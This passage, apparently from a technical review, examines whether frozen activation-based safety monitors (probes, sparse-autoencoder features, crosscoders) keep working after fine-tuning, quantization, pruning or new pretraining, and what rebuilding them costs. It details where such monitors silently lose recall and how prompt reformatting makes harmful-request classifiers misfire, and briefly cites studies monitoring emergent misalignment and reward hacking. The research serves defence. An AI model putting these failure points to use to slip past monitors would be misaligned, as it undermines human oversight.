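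About ten features accounted for most of the change. The ones that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markup around formulas, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The largest change in the separate dictionaries for layers 6 and 13 was less than a quarter of the largest change at layer 27. A monitor for dangerous content in a middle layer might therefore still work fairly well after this kind of training.

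The experiment was an easier test than a real update would be, because Du and colleagues trained the dictionary on activations pooled from the original model and every updated checkpoint. A dictionary trained only on the original model might do worse. Their dictionary also left half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and it could not be used to detect changes in that half.

A team also can't assume that the next training run will change the same features. Across four reinforcement-learning methods, the changes in feature values had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so a list of features that drifted last time is only a rough guide to which ones to check next time.

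### Quantization and pruning

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and they may not think of this as an update. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026), a separate paper from the probe study described earlier, measured how this quantization affects a frozen dictionary's features. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same tokens and calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two. Features with a correlation above 0.9 counted as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, which normally uses 16 bits per weight.

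| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Storing the weights in 8 bits was nearly harmless. At 7 bits, the model's predictions improved slightly on this test, but almost a fifth of the features no longer followed their old pattern closely. A developer who approved the compressed model because it predicted text as well as before would have no reason to suspect a problem with the monitor.

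Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, the simplest method. More careful methods reduce the error, so 4-bit models in actual use may keep more of their features than the last row suggests. However, the test can miss some of the damage because correlation ignores scale. If quantization halved a feature's value on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor with a frozen alarm threshold could miss most of the cases it used to catch.

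A team can use a feature's peak value to partly predict whether it will survive. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. The test covered only the 7,144 of 16,384 features that fire on more than one token in 1,000. Many features for rare dangers would fall below that cutoff.

Dictionaries also appear to tolerate pruning, at least when judged by how well they reconstruct activations. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the Wanda pruning method to remove half of the main weights of Gemma 2 2B. In the residual stream of layer 12, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variation in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the output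 of the layer's feedforward block, where the original dictionary explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

Borobia and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the original and pruned models and found that rare features survived far better than common ones, which would be good news for safety monitors. When they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the features in the rarest fifth had a counterpart in the new dictionary, compared with 15% in the most common fifth. In the seed experiments, by contrast, rare features were generally less repeatable.

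The dictionaries' starting weights may explain the contradiction. In this study, two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1–4% of their features, far fewer than in the experiments described earlier. Dictionaries trained on the original and lightly pruned models shared 50–80%. The researchers treat this gap as proof that they were measuring the effect of pruning. But they used one seed as the reference for the pruning comparisons, and if both dictionaries started from it, their features began with identical directions. Features that rarely fire receive few updates in training, so they would stay near those directions in both dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung raised the same objection to archetypal SAEs. Until someone repeats the pruning comparison with different seeds, it is poor evidence that rare features survive pruning.

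### One dictionary for two versions

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. They trained a separate dictionary on each version and matched features whose values had a correlation above 0.8. Only 959 of the original model's roughly 16,000 features had a match in either copy. A feature for assigning a value to a variable persisted. One for Python's error handling disappeared in the Lua model, which is unsurprising because Lua code doesn't use that syntax. But many of the other losses may have come from retraining the dictionary, and the experiment has no control to separate those from losses caused by fine-tuning.

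A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both versions at once. Its encoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces a single list of feature values $f_j$. Each feature then has two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{old} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{old} + b_{old}, \qquad \hat{x}_{new} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{new} + b_{new}.$$

If a feature matters only in the new version, its direction for the old version should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two directions with the score

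$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{new}\| - \|d_j^{old}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{new}\|, \|d_j^{old}\|)}\right).$$

A score of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, and a score of 1 means the feature exists only in the new version. In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features scored above 0.9 and seemed to come from chat training.

Most of them turned out to be present in the base model too. The crosscoder used an L1 penalty proportional to

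$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{old}\| + \|d_j^{new}\|\right),$$

which can create false novelties in two ways. One is shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength $a$ in the old model, that its feature always fires with the value $f$, and that the crosscoder gives it a direction of length $s$. The part of the loss that depends on $s$ is

$$f^2(a - s)^2 + \lambda f s,$$

which is smallest at $s = a - \lambda/(2f)$, or at zero if that number is negative. A concept that is present but weak in the old model therefore gets no direction there at all.

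The other way is decoupling, in which the crosscoder can represent a shared concept with two features, one for each model, that fire on the same text. The penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so the split doesn't increase the loss.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed new and found the scaling factor that made its contribution best fit the old model's activations. They did the same for the new model, then divided the old model's factor by the new model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means both versions contain it equally.

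They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising the length of the directions. Splitting a concept in two therefore uses up two of the limited places. Nearly all the features that seemed new in this crosscoder passed the test. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotyping remarks, and a third when the user stated something false.

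A monitor built on the base model's dictionary might have no single feature for any of these. But the crosscoder can't show that chat training created them. The two models share one value $f_j$, so a crosscoder can't represent a feature that fires on different inputs in the old and new versions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Their results are therefore compatible with those of *Feature Drift*, although the two papers describe chat training in opposite terms.

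Crosscoders also miss part of what an update does. The team added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap on the first few tokens of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did.

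Small updates are even harder, because most of the dictionary represents what the versions share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a particular narrow behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature responsible for the behaviour in four or five of the ten models, depending on the number of active features. A design that reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the versions found one in all ten.

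An operator who used a crosscoder in a live monitor would have to keep running the old model alongside the new one, because the crosscoder's encoder needs activations from both. A crosscoder is better suited to an audit at the time of the update, when it can suggest which features an existing monitor lacks.

### The prompt's format

About 40% of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on chat template tokens. Much of the difference between a chat model and its base version is thus tied to a few formatting tokens, so a comparison that changes both the template and the model will mix their effects.

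Format can shift features even when the model stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, encoded variants of 1,000 prompts with 27 public dictionaries for eight language models, always reading the features at the same token of the original request. Some variants added irrelevant context or wrapped the request in a different format, while others changed only punctuation or individual words. In all 27 dictionaries, added context and new wrappers changed the features more than the small edits did. The features that moved most consistently also moved in the same direction on 95% of new variants, so these shifts weren't random.

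Mei and Ma then tested the effect on monitors. They trained linear classifiers on dictionary features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts, then froze the classifiers. For each original prompt that a classifier judged correctly, they checked whether the classifier misjudged at least two of ten variants. The margin by which the original prompt had cleared the threshold predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the shifts of at most 20 features, measured on five other variants, raised the AUC to 0.935 and 0.958. A team could use a similar test before any update to find prompts on which a monitor is fragile.

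If an update also changes the template, a fair test therefore runs both the old and new templates through both versions of the model, wherever the model accepts them. Comparing versions under the same template shows the effect of training, and comparing templates within one version shows the effect of format. Users will experience both effects at once, but the remedies differ. If the format caused the change, the operator may be able to give the monitor text in the old layout instead of choosing new features.

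### A newly pretrained model

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compression start from existing weights, so a direction in activation space tends to keep roughly the same role. A model pretrained from scratch starts from new random weights, so its directions need not match those of its predecessor.

The axes of the residual stream have little meaning of their own. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) gives this as a reason to analyse activations through a dictionary instead of number by number. Leaving aside some details of how models rescale their activations, one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every layer's weights to compensate. The model's outputs stay the same, but each activation $x$ becomes $Qx$, where $Q$ is the rotation. An old detector $w$ that used to compute $w \cdot x$ now computes

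$$w \cdot Qx = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot x,$$

so it responds to the direction $Q^{\top} w$ instead of $w$. For a random rotation in 1,536 dimensions, the typical cosine between these two directions is only about 0.02. Even if the new model had learned exactly the same concepts as the old one, the old monitor would be reading noise.

The old encoder often can't run on a different model. Activations have 1,152 dimensions in Gemma 3 1B and 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a detector for one can't be multiplied with an activation from the other. Where the sizes match, the reconstruction error should rise sharply and provide the warning that was missing after reinforcement learning.

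Crosscoders can compare models whose internal coordinates don't match, because they learn separate directions for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to models with different architectures for the first time. Its version sets aside one group of features for each model and another for what the models share. A shared feature has a direction in each model, so a team can use it to look up an old concept in the new model. But the crosscoder learns its own features from scratch, so the old monitor's descriptions, weights and thresholds don't carry over.

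## How much accuracy do frozen monitors lose after an update?

Changes in activations and features matter to a monitor's owner only if they make the monitor less accurate. The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, in which Duan froze monitors, updated the models they were monitoring, and measured the monitors' accuracy again. All the monitors were linear probes, and none used a dictionary.

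### Duan's test of frozen probes

Duan used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and trained probes for four tasks:

- The harmfulness monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
- The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes texts on the same topics, which Duan wrote from templates.
- The personal-data monitor detects text that contains personal information.
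- The refusal monitor separates requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones that look similar, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Its prompts come from XSTest, a public set of 450.

Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different random samples of the training data, then froze them.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Duan trained three adapters, for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data from text, and tested each one both as an add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh LoRA update was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which uses a model already quantized to 4 bits.

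The design combines 2 models, 4 monitors, 12 updates, 6 layers and 5 probe versions, which gives 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 are missing because no public Gemma models existed for three of the quantization methods.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
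| Quantization of weights by more careful methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all quantization cells, 1.9% lost 0.05 or more, compared with 43–54% of the fine-tuning cells. Duan treats a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable, and about one in seven fine-tuning cells fell below that threshold. Duan argues that quantization does less harm because it is designed to preserve a model's outputs, which also keeps its activations nearly the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

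The study has 2,520 cells but fewer independent tests. Merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells as add-on adapters, so those two rows nearly duplicate each other. The main fine-tuning results come from only four adapters per model. Duan did train the safety adapter with three seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024 across them.

The QLoRA row is also hard to compare with the others because it covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* used the same refusal data for both methods, and QLoRA was not consistently worse. On Qwen2.5 7B with 256 training examples, frozen probes lost 0.048 AUC after QLoRA and 0.081 after LoRA.

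### Which monitors failed

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Lost 0.05 or more, all updates | Lost 0.05 or more, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% | 8–12% |

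The last column is calculated from the paper's totals and does not appear in the paper. A third of each monitor's cells involve quantization, and only 16 quantization cells in the study had a large drop, so nearly all the large drops occurred in the other two thirds. A team that fine-tunes its model can therefore expect a frozen personal-data probe to lose 0.05 or more most of the time.

Duan suggests that personal-data probes are fragile because they depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad idea such as harmfulness. One of the three adapter tasks also changed how the model handles personal data. But training on refusals did little damage to the refusal monitor, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its probe.

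The probes in the main results all read the prompt. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. A monitor meant to detect deceptive reasoning would have to read the response, so it may lose more accuracy than the probes in the main results did.

### What a loss of 0.10 in recall means

The harmfulness monitor's AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10. AUC averages over every possible threshold, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms uses only one end of that range. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar gap between the two measures. Across 12 models, one kind of harmful-intent probe had an average AUC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate,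 while another had an AUC of 0.962 and caught 61%.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and assume that 0.1% of them are harmful. This base rate is invented for the example. The number of newly missed harmful requests is then

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.10 = 100.$$

If the monitor caught 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests before the update, it would catch 700 afterwards and miss 300 instead of 200. The 999,000 harmless requests would produce about 9,990 false alarms both before and after the update. Total alarms would fall from 10,790 to 10,690, less than 1%, so an operator who watched only that total would probably not notice. If 1% of all requests were harmful, the monitor would miss 1,000 more harmful requests per million after the update than before it.

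The figure of 0.10 is a median over all twelve updates, including quantization, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. The figure is also imprecise, because the harmfulness test set had about 150 harmless prompts and a 1% false-positive rate therefore allows just one false alarm. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate also assumes that someone chooses a new threshold after the update. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate would change too.

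### The signal moves but survives

A frozen probe may lose accuracy after an update because the model no longer represents the concept, or because it represents the concept in a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the model usually still represented the concept, but in a different direction.

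New probes need labelled examples, but the repair that Duan recommends does not. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe $h$ then computes

$$h(A\,\phi^{M'}(x)),$$

where $\phi^{M'}(x)$ is the updated model's activation on input $x$. One matrix serves every monitor that reads the same layer.

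Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111 without new thresholds, new labels or retraining. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement did not come from applying just any matrix.

A repair counted as successful if the probe regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, a lenient standard that typical results far exceeded. For personal data, the best repaired AUC was 0.853 to 0.861, depending on the update, compared with 0.855 before any update. For harmfulness, it was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan judged the repairs by AUC, so they may not have restored recall at a low false-positive rate to the same degree.

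Dingeto (2026) independently found the same pattern in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Probes on a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, and a matrix and offset fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or shearing the activations in 16 to 64 dimensions.

### Forecasting which probes will fail

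Testing every monitor after every update takes time, so Duan trained models to predict the change in AUC beforehand. The models' inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. Duan compared these models with a lookup table that predicted the average change in similar cells.

Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the cells in exactly the right order:

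| Left out of training | Lookup table | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The predictor helped most with unfamiliar updates. With an unfamiliar model, the improvement fell short of the 0.05 Duan had set as the standard for success, and the study included only two models, so the predictor could learn little about how models differ. If a team could recheck only 30% of its monitors, using the predictor's ranking would increase the share of large drops it caught by up to 38 percentage points over simpler ways of choosing. A correlation of about 0.7 still leaves many cells in the wrong order, and Duan presents the forecast as a way to decide what to test first, not as a replacement for testing.

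Duan tested only two models, both small by current standards, and the high-stakes monitor is an artificial case. Three of the five quantization methods ran only on Qwen. The study also doesn't identify which directions inside the models moved.

### Studies that disagree

A much larger update can do less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model.

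That study and two others used XSTest prompts, with very different results:

| Study | Update | Change in AUC of frozen probes |
|---|---|---|
| Duan | All twelve updates | −0.005 (median) |
| *Relative Representations* | Refusal fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 3B | −0.080 to −0.098 |
| *Relative Representations* | Refusal fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B | −0.048 to −0.081 |
| Tsatsos | Distillation | −0.011 to +0.010 |
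| Tsatsos | Chat training | −0.006 to +0.027 |

Tsatsos also measured how far each update had rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. The angles were 17 to 35 degrees. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ widths apart, then

$$AUC = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

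where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ is the only change, a frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d$. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. Even a large rotation therefore costs a probe little. The probes on the distilled models did better still, keeping 88–98% of the separation when the angles predicted 82–86%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's own direction, where it has no effect on the score.

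Differences in study design might explain the disagreement. Tsatsos chose the layer where the two classes were easiest to separate, while the other two studies summarised results over six fixed layers. Tsatsos also gave the models raw text and averaged the last eight tokens, whereas Duan's probes read a single token at the end of a chat-formatted prompt. Tsatsos's probes started with AUCs of only 0.88 to 0.93, because the test always used kinds of prompt absent from training. No one has varied these choices one at a time, so a team can't assume that its probe will behave like any of the three.

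The old threshold became less reliable even where AUC held up. On harmless prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms 29–42% of the time in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

*Relative Representations* also tested a design that held up better. Its probe reads the angles between the model's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, using all six layers at once. After refusal fine-tuning, it lost at most 0.012 of AUC on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model. Versions that read one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.130 on the 7B model, so much of the benefit there seems to come from combining layers. The researchers did not report results for an ordinary probe on six combined layers, which would have shown whether the reference prompts were needed.

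### Probes that last through pretraining

One kind of probe lost little accuracy over most of a pretraining run. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a partly trained model would correctly answer questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A probe trained on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after 200,000 training steps had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. On Apertus 8B, another open model, a probe's AUC fell from 0.781 after 400,000 steps to 0.743 after 2.6 million.

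The probe is a small neural network that reads every layer, and it predicts task success rather than detecting danger. The linear version had an AUC of only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so the study provides no evidence about how long a useful linear probe would last. The AUC of a version that trained LoRA adapters fell from 0.674 to 0.568.

The durable probe may also have learned which questions are hard, and a question's difficulty doesn't change as the model trains. The probe's input includes the embeddings of the question's words. When Liu and colleagues damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. A probe that relied mainly on the model's internal state should have predicted a larger drop.

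### A frozen dictionary during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen dictionary with other fixed ways of monitoring a model during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets, some of which make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

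Their main monitor used seven directions taken from the original model, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They trained a regression on four of the datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from the other three.

| Representation | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
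|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Frozen dictionary | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The linear regression was the best option tested with the dictionary; other versions missed up to 41.9%. Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the dictionary was not much better than an arbitrary choice.

This is weak evidence against dictionary monitors in general. The dictionary had 256 features for activations of about 4,000 numbers, so it could represent only a small part of what the model computes. The monitor judged a whole checkpoint from an average over 115 prompts rather than judging single requests. The team also trained the regression on labelled checkpoints of fine-tuned models, so they did not build the monitor before any update and then freeze it.

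The seven-trait monitor detected misalignment more often than it predicted it. Across 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm before misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4.

Nghiem and colleagues also calibrated a monitor on LoRA runs and applied it to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Its AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. As with Tsatsos's probes, the ranking transferred better than the threshold.

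### Would a dictionary monitor hold up better?

A monitor that adds up many features could be more robust than one that uses a single feature, because errors in different features may cancel out. Suppose an update adds an error of typical size $\sigma$ to each of $m$ equally weighted features, and that the errors of any two features have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error in their average is

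$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}.$$

With 1,000 features and independent errors, this is only 3% of $\sigma$. But if the correlation between errors is just 0.1, it rises to 32% of $\sigma$, and adding more features barely reduces it.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, five directions accounted for at least 97% of the variation in how different fine-tuning runs moved each model's average activation. Features whose detectors overlap with those directions would tend to move together. A new alarm threshold can't always correct this shared shift, because the shift can switch a feature on for some inputs and off for others, which changes how the monitor ranks those inputs.

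A feature's threshold can make a monitor more or less robust to an update. On most harmless inputs, the feature's raw output is well below the threshold, so a small drift leaves its value at zero and causes no false alarm. A probe has no such buffer. But if the raw output on a harmful input is 1.2 times the threshold, an update that lowers it by a quarter, to 0.9 times the threshold, reduces the feature's value to zero. A monitor that uses only this feature then misses the input, and changing the alarm threshold can't recover it. A probe whose score fell by a quarter would still carry some of the signal, so its operator could lower the alarm threshold to recover the missed cases.

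This kind of failure is also hard to notice. A feature that detects a rare danger is inactive on almost all traffic even when it works, so the monitor's owner has to test it on known examples to tell whether it has broken or the danger just hasn't occurred.

When Gemma 2 2B was quantized to 4 bits, only 12% of the dictionary features in Duan's other study survived, while the frozen probes lost almost no accuracy. This suggests that individual features are more fragile than probes, but the comparison is rough because the probe study used a more accurate rounding method.

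Fine-tuning might also move a concept partly outside what the old dictionary can represent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well dictionaries could reconstruct the direction that controls refusals in Gemma's chat model. The base model's dictionary produced a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, an error of about 31 degrees. After further training on chat data, the dictionary reached 0.98. By Tsatsos's calculation, a 31-degree error would not necessarily ruin a monitor, but it adds to any error the update causes.

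A dictionary monitor that uses hundreds of features will probably lose accuracy about as often as a plain probe, since both depend on the same activations. A monitor that uses only one or a few features is riskier. Both judgements are inferences from studies of probes and of features, because no published study appears to have tested either one directly.

### The missing test

To test this directly, researchers would build a dictionary monitor on one version of a model, freeze all of it, update the model and measure the monitor's accuracy on labelled requests. Several studies come close. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used dictionary features to detect cheating in fine-tuned models, but its dictionaries were trained on activations from those same models. Wang and colleagues chose their toxic persona feature only after seeing how fine-tuning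 had changed GPT-4o's features. Du and colleagues tracked features through reinforcement learning but did not test a monitor.

The materials for the experiment are public. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* has already applied Google's ready-made dictionaries to Gemma 3 1B while training it on four tasks, so researchers could repeat that procedure and add monitors. They would train four on the same labelled requests, using

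- the single best feature;
- about 20 features;
- about 1,000 features;
- a plain probe on the same layer and tokens, as the comparison.

They would then freeze all four and apply Duan's updates and full fine-tuning. Each kind of fine-tuning needs several training runs, because testing extra layers and probe versions doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. The prompt format should stay the same throughout.

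The test set has to be much larger than Duan's. With 10,000 harmless requests, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to measure a change in that rate. About 1,000 harmful requests would be enough to detect a 0.10 drop in recall. The researchers should report recall and false alarms at the old threshold, and recall after setting a new threshold.

Developers could find out why a monitor failed by retraining its final classifier on the updated model with the same features, then trying new features from the same dictionary. If retraining restores the accuracy, the old features still carry the information. If accuracy returns only with new features, the original selection is out of date. If neither works but a new probe trained directly on the model's activations does, the dictionary no longer captures the information the monitor needs.

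They could also apply Duan's matrix $A$ before the encoder. An approximate match may be good enough for a probe but still leave some features on the wrong side of their thresholds. If the repair works anyway, a team could keep its old dictionary, feature descriptions and alarm rules after fine-tuning, but it would have to run some unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model.

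## What does it cost to carry over or rebuild a monitor?

If realignment doesn't restore a monitor after an update, its owner has to repair the dictionary another way or build a new one. Building a new dictionary for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a day on a single GPU. Checking features and labelling examples can take people longer, and they have to do much of this work even if the old dictionary still works.

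### Six steps

Rebuilding a dictionary monitor means repeating most of the steps that produced it:

| Step | Labels needed | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations from the updated model | None | Choosing text that resembles the service's traffic |
| Train the dictionary | None | Choosing its width and sparsity |
| Name the features | None | Checking the descriptions |
| Choose features and fit their weights | Harmful and harmless examples | Rejecting features that fire for irrelevant reasons |
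| Set the alarm threshold | Harmless examples | Deciding how many false alarms are tolerable |
| Validate | Separate harmful and harmless examples | Deciding whether the monitor is good enough |

A team can usually reuse its labelled prompts, because a harmful request is still harmful when a new model reads it. But the updated model writes new answers, and these need new labels. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos automated this labelling. Each of their models answered 1,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked every answer as safe or unsafe. This takes little effort, but the monitor also learns the classifier's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels can't reveal them.

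Some monitors need fewer steps. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, built a toxicity detector from dictionary features without naming any of them or fitting any weights. For each language, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and gave every feature the score

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{clean}),$$

where a feature fires on a text if its value is above zero on any token. The detector raises an alarm if any of the top few features fires. On 1,000 other English texts, its F1 was above 0.90 at the best layer. However, half of those texts were toxic. If precision and recall were both 90%, the detector would flag 10% of the clean texts, far too many for live traffic. An operator would have to add an adjustable threshold and find enough harmless examples to set it.

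### Compute for one layer

Suppose a monitor reads one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. The activations have 4,096 numbers, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and the team trains it on 2 billion tokens. The encoder and decoder each have $4{,}096 \times 65{,}536$ weights. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections. The SAE therefore needs about

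$$6 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \times (2 \times 10^9) \approx 6.4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. The language model also has to process the text to produce the activations, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^9) = 3.2 \times 10^{19}.$$

The whole job takes about 27 hours on an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, assuming a plausible sustained speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Running the language model takes 22 of those hours. The model only needs to run up to the layer the monitor reads, so a dictionary for the middle layer would take about 16 hours.

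Measurements from Google's first public collection of dictionaries support the SAE part of this estimate. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one training step for a dictionary of about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, running at 50.8% of their peak speed. That is about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations, close to the $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ that the formula gives for a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B.

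The estimate depends more on the amount of training text. Training on 8 billion tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues did for dictionaries with 65,536 features, would raise the total to about 107 hours. Training on the 136 billion tokens that Tillman and Mossing used in their main run would take about 1,800 hours, or 76 days on one GPU.

Storing the activations saves time if the team wants to train more than one dictionary. Training ten dictionaries with different seeds and pooling them, which made features more repeatable on GPT-2, would take about 67 hours instead of 270, because all ten runs could read the same activations. At 32 bits per number, 2 billion activations take up about 33 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. But the disk would have to deliver about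 2 gigabytes a second to keep one H100 busy.

### Full collections

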